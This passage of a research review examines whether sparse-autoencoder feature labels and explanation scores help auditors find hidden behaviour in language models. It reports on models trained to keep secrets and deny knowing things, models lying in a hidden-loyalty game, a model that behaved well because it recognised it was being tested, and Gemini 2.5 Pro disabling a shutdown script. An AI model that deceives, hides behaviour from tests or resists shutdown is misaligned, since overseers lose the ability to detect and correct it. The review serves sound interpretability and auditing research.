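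One of Zhong and colleagues' examples suggests why. The model's rule was to buy used cars and reject new ones. When the tool selected features by their estimated influence on the decision, the labels had little to do with cars. They included "code structure and related programming concepts" and "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". When the tool instead filtered labels for words about cars, it found "phrases indicating the condition and quality of items", but also many labels about car brands and models, and some of those features had higher scores. The auditor could see that the model was processing the car's condition, but not that its decision depended on it.

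Zhong and colleagues confirmed this across 80 car-buying models by counting how often labels mentioned each piece of information. With one feature selection method, labels mentioned a car's condition an average of 123 times when the rule used it and 110 times when it did not. By comparison, relevance patching gave condition an average score of 9.0 when the rule used it and 2.5 when it did not. Overall, label counts were no better than chance at identifying which information mattered, with an average AUC of 0.50 to 0.51.

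Higher explanation scores would therefore be unlikely to solve the problem. A feature for "condition" should be active whenever the prompt describes a car's condition, and a good label would describe that pattern. It would still leave out how the feature affects this particular decision.

A different method might still make better use of the same features. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try to improve the auditor for about 25 hours. It tested 78 versions and found modest improvements, but discarded its attempts to use SAE features. Pando's strict limit on questions may also put labels at a disadvantage. In AuditBench, labels about AI policy were useful because the agent could follow them up, while Pando's auditors had to infer the rule without any further tests.

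### Extracting secrets

Labels may be more useful when the auditor already knows what kind of secret to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep three kinds of secret and compared ways of extracting them. Some hinted at a secret word without ever stating it. Others behaved as if they knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A third group followed coded instructions without revealing them.

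*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAE-based methods were the best white-box methods, meaning those that use a model's internals, for only one of the three secrets, gender. For the other two, the best white-box methods were based on the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations directly into likely tokens. Among black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, the most successful was to have the model write the user's next message, starting with words such as "The secret is".

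Gender is a favourable case for labels because the auditor only has to choose between two answers. SAEs also often have clear features for gendered names and pronouns, as the repair of the biased classifier showed. A secret word is harder because it could be almost anything. The SAE might not have a feature for it, and if it did, the auditor would still have to pick the right label from all the others.

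Karvonen and colleagues propose describing activations with an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An auditor can ask an oracle a chosen question about the activations on a particular prompt, whereas an SAE label gives the same general description wherever the feature is active. An oracle could in principle avoid errors like the economics label for "capital" on the Dallas prompt, because it doesn't rely on a label written from other texts.

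In these tests, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For coded instructions, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of the three secrets. It was asked directly about the secret, so these tests also depend on the auditor knowing what to ask. In AuditBench, the agent did not know what to ask. Oracles beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours there but did worse overall than the three tools that generated many prompts.

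Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often gives wrong answers and doesn't indicate when an answer is uncertain. Researchers can score a feature's label before anyone uses it, but an oracle writes a new answer each time, so high accuracy on other questions is only indirect evidence that a new answer is right.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Auditing games may make labels look more useful than they would be in practice. When researchers train a narrow behaviour into a model, its activations may contain concepts unrelated to the prompt. An auditor can then simply look for labels that don't fit the prompt. Most behaviour has causes in the prompt, so no label stands out in this way.

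Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose without special training. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the actual range is 2 to 11. To test whether the parameter names caused the error, an investigating agent changed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The error rate fell from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30.

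Karvonen and colleagues collected many experiments like this and turned them into claims, each stating that a particular prompt edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were still plausible, because the investigating agent had considered them worth testing.

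Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the control condition, it had only the original conversation. In the others, it could also use one of three tools: an SAE with labels from Neuronpedia, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of each activation. With the SAE, it could make five requests per claim, each returning labels for the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens, for a maximum of 2,400 labels.

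None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the SAE changed the area under the curve by −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. The conclusion was the same with more or fewer requests allowed or tokens shown, with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus, with a second model tested, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

The tools' output changed some of Opus's estimates, but the improvements were offset by cases where the output misled Opus or left out the relevant information. The main difficulty was similar to the one in Pando. To judge a claim, Opus had to determine whether one thing caused another, such as whether the parameter names caused the wrong range, but the tools usually described both things without the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause and effect for only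 0.6% of the claims whose edits did change the behaviour. SAE labels are even less suited to showing cause and effect, because each describes a single feature.

Karvonen and colleagues' results for SAE labels mostly agree with those of AuditBench, which found that SAEs provided little benefit overall, despite a few successes. They overstate the contrast with earlier auditing games for SAEs, because they describe all three kinds of tool as having provided clear uplift in those games and cite AuditBench as an example.

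The test has two limits. Opus could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Labels might be more useful to an auditor who can amplify a feature and see what happens. The claims also concern behaviour that a simple edit to the prompt can explain, so an auditor can investigate it without any interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result mainly as a warning for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised it was being tested.

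Another objection is that interpretability tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a puzzling behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the tool's output, and asked for five possible causes. The models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in all of them, so the tool wasn't needed to suggest the hypothesis in these cases.

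But those models started with a description of something odd. Auditors who don't yet know what is odd about a model have much less information to start from, and Karvonen and colleagues agree that suggesting hypotheses could be valuable in that case. AuditBench's default agent was in this situation, and it found the bias against AI regulation only once in 16 attempts because it had no reason to ask about it.

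## When have plausible labels misled analysts?

When AuditBench's agent ignored the relevant label about competitive programming, it only missed a lead, but an auditor who trusts a misleading label may reach a false conclusion. For example, the engineer with the refund chatbot may decide that it is being honest because a feature labeled "deception" is inactive. Researchers have documented several labels that could cause mistakes like this, but they rarely report the labels' explanation scores. Most of these cases are therefore evidence that plausible labels can fail, but not that high-scoring labels can.

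### Deception features that stayed silent during lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception labels with a game based on Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden loyalties. The language model reads a transcript in which it secretly leads one faction and wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, they ask which side the model is on, and it will probably lose unless it lies. All 38 models tested were instructed to play ruthlessly, and all of them lied at least once.

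The researchers searched the Gemma Scope labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood" and expected the matching features to be active when a Gemma model lied. But the features labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

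They then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a version of the game about snails and slugs. They adjusted more than 100 features whose labels concerned deception or related subjects, such as identity and concealment. Turning a deception feature all the way down did not make the model honest, and it still claimed to be a snail. It also lied when the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either extreme. By contrast, adjusting a feature labeled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

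The most likely explanation is that the deception labels describe text about deception. A sentence about bananas usually contains words related to bananas, but "I am a Snail" is a lie only because of the role the model has been given. A feature for discussions of lying could therefore have an accurate label and a high detection score, yet be inactive when the model lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may instead be inaccurate, or that deception may be spread across many features. Word-by-word activations would help decide between these explanations, because the game's rules mention deception by name and a feature for the topic should activate on those words.

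The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary. They had no computing budget, ran 2 to 30 trials per model and picked the features by hand. They describe the steering results mostly through examples, without success rates for each feature, and report no explanation scores.

Suppressing three features at once did occasionally stop the lying, but made the text much less coherent. Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest, so at least one deception label was a useful lead. Amplifying "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, which nobody would have predicted from the label.

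Searching for "deception" would also have missed the features that stood out in the paper's other experiment, on insider trading. Across 149 prompts, DeLeeuw and colleagues compared Llama's activations when it made an illegal trade with those when it refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation". These features may reflect the subject matter rather than dishonesty, and the paper reports no test of whether they predict the model's behaviour on new prompts.

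### Features kept because they worked

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success with features they kept only if steering changed the model's answer. Their prompts give Qwen3-4B a secret key and an instruction to hide it, and then a user asks for the key. The researchers count an answer as deceptive if it does not reveal the key.

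They found candidates by building attribution graphs and following the edges from words such as "hidden" and "private" to features with labels about secrecy, concealment or negation. They then steered each candidate and kept it if the answer flipped. The resulting list has 112 features, although one appears three times under slightly different labels. Steering against the ten that occurred most often made the model reveal the key on every prompt where it had previously withheld it.

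| | DeLeeuw and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Lying about a role to win a game | Withholding a key as instructed |
| Choice of features | Search of the labels | Graphs and labels, then a steering test |
| Features steered together | Usually one | Ten, or the two most central |
| Strongest suppression | Lowest setting on a dashboard | Minus four times the original activation |
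| Result | The lies continued | The model always revealed the key |

The contrast is a reason to test features before relying on them, but it does not isolate the effect of the selection method. Withholding a key when instructed to is closer to keeping a secret than to lying, so labels about secrets fit the behaviour directly. The instruction also contains words such as "hidden", so reversing the features that respond to those words may simply erase the instruction, and the model would then answer the user's question.

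The steering test also removed candidates that did not change the answer, and the paper doesn't say how many, so we can't tell how often a label about secrecy pointed to a feature that mattered. The control groups came from the remaining features, so the paper lacks a comparison with features that had unrelated labels, which would have shown whether the labels helped.

Even features that passed the test differed greatly in their effects. The two most central of the top ten, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", were enough to make the model reveal the key every time. Pairs drawn from the other eight worked 45.8% of the time on average, though labels such as "hiding or concealing" and "darkness and secrecy" seem just as relevant.

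More surprisingly, amplifying the top ten secrecy features often made the model less secretive, contrary to their labels. It revealed the key on 50% of the prompts where it had previously withheld it, and withheld the key on 21% of the prompts where it had previously revealed it. Lim and colleagues only tested amplification to six times each feature's original activation, which may have disrupted the model too much for it to follow the instruction. Anthropic's earlier experiments with social bias also produced off-target effects.

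These labels have no explanation scores, and scores might not have helped anyone choose among them, because features with the same label can all score well. On the list, 29 features have only the label "secret", and one of them is among the ten most common. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that about 100 features share the label "plural nouns".

### "Reasoning" features that respond to "wait"

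Another common way to find features is to compare their activity on two kinds of text. Researchers often call a feature a "reasoning feature" if it is more active on step-by-step solutions than on direct answers. But step-by-step solutions also contain many more words such as "wait", "but" and "let".

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features that seem to track reasoning respond to the reasoning itself or to particular words. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between text with reasoning and text without it. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

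For the remaining features, the researchers used a language model to search for counterexamples. The model wrote passages that contained no reasoning but still activated the features, and it reworded reasoning passages so that they no longer did. No feature met all of the study's criteria for tracking reasoning itself. In a small test, steering the features made little difference to benchmark results.

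Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour such words. Suppose reasoning text produces the activation

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions. The variation stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. If the SAE's directions match these exactly, the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to zero.

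With $a = b = 1$, $k-1 = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75. The variation has the same total strength, but it is spread over 100 coefficients of only about 0.1 each, so most of them become zero. The paper's bound implies that at most 1.4% of the variation's squared magnitude remains. This idealised model explains only why an SAE might keep the cue, not what any particular feature represents.

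The name "reasoning feature" comes from how the researchers selected the features, not from an explainer, so it has no explanation score. An ordinary label that mentioned "wait" might have prevented the mistake.

### The same sentence in another language

A label such as "violent content" suggests that the feature responds to violence in any language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests this assumption with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text from one alphabet to the other letter by letter without changing any of the words.

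The study uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, along with rewordings that native speakers checked. It selects features of Gemma 3 27B that are active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, because these probably respond to meaning rather than to particular words. It then keeps the features whose Neuronpedia labels describe content. If the label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it is not:

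| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The features were inactive 77% to 96% of the time on unrelated sentences, so they carried information about content even in Serbian. But they were less reliable than you would expect from their labels. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

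The difference between the two scripts can't come from meaning. The most likely explanation is that the model saw little Serbian Cyrillic in training, although the evidence is indirect. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, and most Serbian text is in the Latin alphabet. The gap between languages was even larger in Gemma 3 1B, where the miss rate in the last layer tested was 5.9% for reworded English and 53.8% for Serbian.

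The comparison between languages somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the study chose features that were already active on the English and Russian sentences and recorded activity only at the last token. A feature for athletes might be active on the skier's name and inactive by the end of the sentence, so someone monitoring every token would probably miss fewer cases.

The author also checked 60 misses by hand and found the labeled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had been active on English and Russian sentences without the concept, so the label was incomplete even in those languages. For instance, one feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The study does not report explanation scores for the labels. A score based on English text could show that a label is incomplete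 in English, but not that the feature fails in Serbian.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Before researchers began using language models to write labels, they knew that a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the text they examine. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. They looked for patterns in the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

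On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles. Its top examples were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On passages from Wikipedia, the top examples described events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. On sentences from novels, the top examples described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. Someone who had seen only the Quora examples could have written a convincing label about songs that would not have helped predict the neuron's top examples in the other two collections.

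Across four text collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Annotators also looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether each group contained top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups for neurons, compared with 14% of the random groups. But they also found one in 82% of the groups for random directions in BERT's activations. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

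The paper's explanation is that sentences from each collection occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. The sentences farthest along any direction often come from the same small neighbourhood, so they share a theme even if the direction does not represent it. The theme changes with the collection because each collection has different neighbourhoods at its edge.

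This case predates explanation scores, so it is about the interpretation of examples. The problem may also be milder for SAE features, because their labels kept much the same meaning across text collections in tests by van der Ben and colleagues.

### High scores and failed tests

There seems to be no published case of an analyst relying on a label with a known high score and then failing at a practical task. The closest evidence comes from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which tested 300 of OpenAI's GPT-2 labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

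For each label, a language model listed words and phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also collected sentences that activated the neuron and checked whether the activating words fitted the label. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fitted its label, and the label fitted 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about a Wednesday evening but not on "Thursday".

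The scoring method could easily miss such errors. It used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron labeled "year 2000 and 2001" that activates only on "2000". If "2001" appears in 1 passage in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

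Among the 300 labels, those with higher scores did no better on the new test (a correlation of −0.1). The narrow range of scores weakens this evidence against the score, because all the labels scored between 0.8 and 1, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The new test also counted any activation above zero, while the original score gave more weight to strong activations.

In a further test, the researchers took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the concept in its label, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the answer in this way. Editing one of these neurons would therefore probably not change how the model handles years, despite the high score. But the label may not be the reason, since changing a single neuron usually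 has little effect on the output.

Candidate labels can also influence analysts more than scores do. In *DECODE* (2026), participants could use activating examples, groups of similar candidate labels and scores to judge labels. Only one participant consulted the scores, and they never changed that person's judgement. For one feature, a participant couldn't find a concept in the examples and borrowed "careful examination of records" from the candidate labels. After rereading the examples, the participant found several mismatches and marked the label for revision.

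### Checks that would have caught the errors

Each of these mistakes has a fairly simple check:

| What the label or name suggested | Check |
|---|---|
| A "deception" feature is active when the model lies | Compare its activity on known lies and on honest answers with similar wording |
| Amplifying "secrets/confidentiality" makes the model more secretive | Steer in both directions at several strengths, on new prompts, alongside features with unrelated labels |
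| A "reasoning" feature tracks reasoning | Insert its top words into ordinary text, and reword the reasoning without them |
| "Olympic athletes" applies in every language | Translate sentences about athletes and record activity on every token |
| A neuron represents song titles | Read top examples from several text collections, and compare them with those for random directions |
| "Days of the week" covers all seven days | Write a sentence for each day |

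Some errors appear only when an analyst compares a feature with a similar one. A participant in *DECODE* saw that one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Comparing it with a paired feature that was active only on "state" revealed that the first feature skipped that word, so the obvious label, "words beginning with 'sta'", would have been too broad. Analysts would also find it easier to notice that a suggested label doesn't fit if they read the examples first.

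The check for deception is the hardest because it requires cases in which someone already knows that the model is lying. Games can provide such cases, but a feature that detects lies in a game might still miss a chatbot's false promise of a refund.

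## How should the usefulness of a label be measured?

Researchers can measure a label's uplift on a task directly, or keep scoring labels on how well they describe their features. Scoring requires few resources, and accurate descriptions should help with many tasks. Explanation scores could replace task experiments if someone first showed that higher-scoring labels produce more uplift. An experiment could test this, but it would need many runs.

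### People, tasks and automatic measures

The argument for testing explanations on tasks is older than SAE labels. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, people use the explanation to do a real job, such as diagnosing patients. In the next, people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for the explanation's quality.

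Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores belong to the cheapest level, because a language model does the judging. Annotators for *SAEExplainer* did a simplified task, using labels to guess which text activated a feature. AuditBench doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because its auditor does a fairly realistic task but is a language model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider automatic measures most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation being evaluated, and sometimes acceptable while a method is immature. They also ask that the evaluation match the claim. By that standard, a paper can use detection scores to show that its labels describe activations better, but it needs a different test to show that the labels make auditing easier.

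Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed finding out which quick measures to trust by building a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people performed the task using that method. Patterns in the table would show which tasks have similar requirements, and so which methods might suit a new task. For labels, the columns could be different explainers and the rows could include steering, circuit tracing and auditing. They acknowledged that the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment.

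### A prediction test that missed a difference

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether a simplified task gives the same results as a real one. They simulated an AI that decides whether fat makes up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. In one experiment, 183 people looked at 24 plates and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendations and explanations.

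Those who received explanations saw two kinds. One showed four other plates the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI made mistakes on a quarter of the plates.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making one's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI more with similar plates | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
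| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

In the prediction experiment, accuracy did not differ between the two kinds of explanation. When people made their own decisions, explanations that showed similar plates helped them catch the AI's mistakes much better than ones that listed ingredients, yet most people trusted the ingredient lists more. Asking analysts which labels they find helpful would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring how well analysts perform with them.

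Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. Predicting the AI's decision requires studying the explanation, but people making their own decisions can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. In a small follow-up study that fits this account, eleven people thought aloud while making their own decisions, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction experiment.

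A detection test also makes the judge pay attention to the label, because there is little else to go on. An auditor sees the same label among hundreds of others and may overlook it or accept it without checking. The food study shows that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters in use, though it can't show that explanation scores mislead auditors. It also gives a reason to compare labels with raw activating passages. People in the study could notice that the similar plates didn't match the one in front of them, and analysts may likewise spot a feature's exceptions more easily in passages than in a one-line summary.

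### The case for tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends that researchers check their progress on "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and stand in for a larger goal, such as detecting deception in future models. (Buçinca and colleagues use the same term for the prediction exercises they criticise.) Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

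The team's main evidence is its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It found designs that reduced the error, but didn't know how small the error had to be or what reducing it further would make possible. It learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, even though the results were disappointing. Explanation scores have the same problem. If a new explainer increases the average detection score from 0.75 to 0.80, the engineer with the refund chatbot still doesn't know whether the faulty feature will be easier to find.

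Tasks also allow a fair comparison with simpler methods. The post describes an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress this detection, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to the DeepMind team, SAEs did not beat ordinary steering on this task, despite researchers' efforts to find cleaner directions with them.

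The team also warns against relying too heavily on any one task. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark full of such statements and still miss strategic deception. The task doesn't have to be practical. It can be a prediction that tests researchers' understanding of a model and could turn out to be wrong. Predicting a feature's activations from its label would count, but researchers would still have to explain what larger goal it serves.

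### Objections to judging labels by tasks

Some critics worry that this approach discourages basic research. A commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that researchers who must name an application in advance may never make such discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the DeepMind team, also objects to keeping the tools of interpretability while judging success by a chosen downstream measure. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The objection is a good reason to study features without an application in mind, but it doesn't support a claim that certain labels are already useful for auditing.

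Another reply is that accuracy matters in its own right. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If so, researchers can assess whether a label is accurate without checking whether it helped anyone. But they are concerned with causal explanations of how a model works, and a label can get a high detection score without describing anything the feature causes. Their argument is therefore a better reason to value accurate labels than to value high detection scores.

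Accuracy seems necessary for understanding, at least in a modest sense. It isn't always necessary for success at a task, since the label "function words and punctuation" could lead an engineer to remove the right gender feature for the wrong reason. The misleading "deception" labels suggest that accuracy isn't sufficient either.

Results depend on the analyst's skill, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list expertise and available time among the factors that probably determine which explanations people need. This doesn't invalidate the results, because a label's usefulness varies between users. Researchers can keep skill from biasing a comparison by assigning analysts to labels at random, but they can't assume that a result for novices or for a small language model will hold for experts.

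A result on one task may not apply to another. In SAEBench, for example, larger SAEs generally had higher explanation scores but were mostly worse at removing a bias. A single explanation score has the same problem, because it can't rank labels correctly for two tasks when they require different properties in a label.

A tool may also get credit for something that prompting would have revealed. In the DeepMind team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. An investigator with SAE labels might have reached the same conclusion and credited the labels. Task experiments can avoid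 this problem by including a control group without labels.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools help predict the effects of prompt edits. Constructing the test cost about $3,300 in API calls for each set of roughly 1,700 to 2,000 investigations, not counting the cost of running the models under study. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labeling a million features costs about $200. Researchers who want to compare dozens of explainers can't run a large task experiment for each one, so they will need a cheap measure at some stage.

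The hardest objection to answer is that experiments need tasks with known answers, while interpretability tools matter most when nobody knows the answer. For example, Anthropic has used these tools to investigate whether its models recognised tests without saying so, with no known answer to check against. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the best available option is to use questions of the same form whose answers are known. This seems reasonable, but a tool that succeeds on those questions may still fail on the harder cases, especially if researchers planted the behaviour that the questions ask about.

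### What experts did with the scores

*DECODE* shows how analysts behave when they can see labels, activating passages and scores. The tool covers 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b, with three candidate labels per feature and three scores per label. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features by whether they had good labels, poor labels or no coherent pattern.

They first compared features in pairs. The tool selected pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold, initially 0.40, and displayed their activating passages together. The participant then decided whether the two features represented distinct ideas or divided one idea arbitrarily. This comparison exposed the "sta" feature that skips "state". Scoring the paired feature alone would not have revealed the problem, because its label, about references to "state", was accurate. Such failures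 seem rare in this SAE. After software extended each participant's decisions to the remaining features, it had placed only 18 to 57 of them in this category.

The scores had little influence on the participants. One thought that low scores reflected ambiguous passages more than bad labels, and another reread the passages when a score was below chance but found no new pattern.

Automatic rules did not clearly do better than participants. The study compared both approaches with reference judgements for 233 features. Rules based on scores and similarity between features identified only 10% of the features with no coherent pattern, compared with 67% to 87% for the participants' results. The rules classified 58% of these features as having good labels. But the participants were stricter in general, and recognised only 55% to 75% of the features with good labels, compared with 84% for the rules.

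These figures have several limitations. The rules accepted labels with an average score as low as 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5, so a stricter cutoff might have caught more of the incoherent features. The reference judgements are not independent, because one of the tool's developers made them with help from a language model and the same evidence that participants saw. Nobody used the labels for a task, so we can't tell from the study whether ignoring the scores was a mistake.

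One participant read the candidate labels before the passages and later reversed three decisions. In one case, the label "missing" led the participant to look for that word and overlook phrases such as "citation omitted". Experiments that give analysts both labels and passages may need to account for reading order, because it could change the result.

### An experiment that varies only the labels

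To find out whether explanation scores predict usefulness, researchers need to change the labels while keeping the features and the task the same. They could do this with AuditBench's 56 models. For each model, they would select a set of features without looking at the labels, perhaps those whose activity changed most in training. Every auditor of that model would get the same features, active on the same tokens, but with different text beside them:

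| Condition | Text beside each feature |
|---|---|
| High-scoring labels | One of the best of ten labels for the feature |
| Low-scoring labels | One of the worst of the ten |
| Shuffled labels | A high-scoring label that belongs to another feature |
| No labels | The feature's number |
| Raw examples | Passages that activate the feature |

Comparing how well auditors do with high-scoring and low-scoring labels tests whether the score predicts usefulness. Comparing high-scoring labels with no labels measures how much the labels help, and comparing shuffled labels with no labels shows whether wrong labels do harm. If auditors do as well with raw examples as with high-scoring labels, they could have interpreted the features themselves, and the labels mainly save reading time.

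Scores are noisy, so if the researchers used the same passages to select the best label and to measure its score, part of its advantage would be luck. They should select labels with one set of passages and measure their scores with another. Both sets should resemble the conversations in the audit. They should also include near misses, because vague labels will otherwise score too well. The rival labels should be about the same length, so that auditors don't benefit simply from having more text.

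Neither the auditors nor the judge who marks their answers should know which labels are in use. This can be hidden for the three sets of labels, but auditors who get only numbers or passages will notice that they have no labels. Agents can repeat an audit with no memory of earlier attempts, but people would remember, so each person would audit a given model once and work under different conditions on different models.

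For model $m$ and label set $j$, let $U_{mj}$ be the uplift in the success rate and $s_{mj}$ the labels' average explanation score. The researchers could then fit

$$U_{mj} = a_m + b\,s_{mj} + e_{mj},$$

where $e_{mj}$ is noise. The slope $b$ measures how much uplift increases with the score. If $b$ is 0.4, raising the average score from 0.75 to 0.85 increases the success rate by 4 percentage points.

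The separate intercept $a_m$ for each model matters because some models may have both features that are easy to describe and behaviour that is easy to find. Without the intercepts, scores would then appear to predict uplift even if better labels made no difference.

This regression should exclude the shuffled labels. Their scores would be close to 0.5, and their failure could produce a positive slope even if reasonable labels with different scores were equally useful. Adding medium-scoring labels would be better, because it could show whether the benefit levels off as scores rise. The researchers should also plan a second analysis restricted to features related to the hidden behaviour, because an auditor may need only three good labels out of a thousand, and the average over all thousand would barely reflect them.

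### How many runs it would take

AuditBench ran each agent 896 times, 16 on each model. With $n$ runs per condition and a success rate near $p$, the smallest difference between two conditions that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For $n = 896$ and $p = 0.4$, the square root is 0.0231, so $\delta$ is about 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. The difference between high-scoring and low-scoring labels could easily be smaller than that, because SAE labels as a whole added little in AuditBench. Detecting a 4-point difference would take about 2,350 runs per condition, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 9,400.

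These figures assume independent runs, but runs on the same model tend to have similar outcomes. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in success that comes from differences between models. If each condition used a different set of 56 models, the variance would grow by a factor of $1 + 15\rho$. With $\rho = 0.3$, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 6.5 to about 15 points.

Using the same models in every condition helps a great deal, because a model that is hard to audit lowers the success rate in all of them. But labels may help more on some models than on others. AuditBench's SAE labels, for example, helped on the model with a bias against AI regulation but had little effect overall. If $\tau$ is the share of variation that comes from such differences, the variance changes by a factor of

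$$1 - \rho + 16\tau.$$

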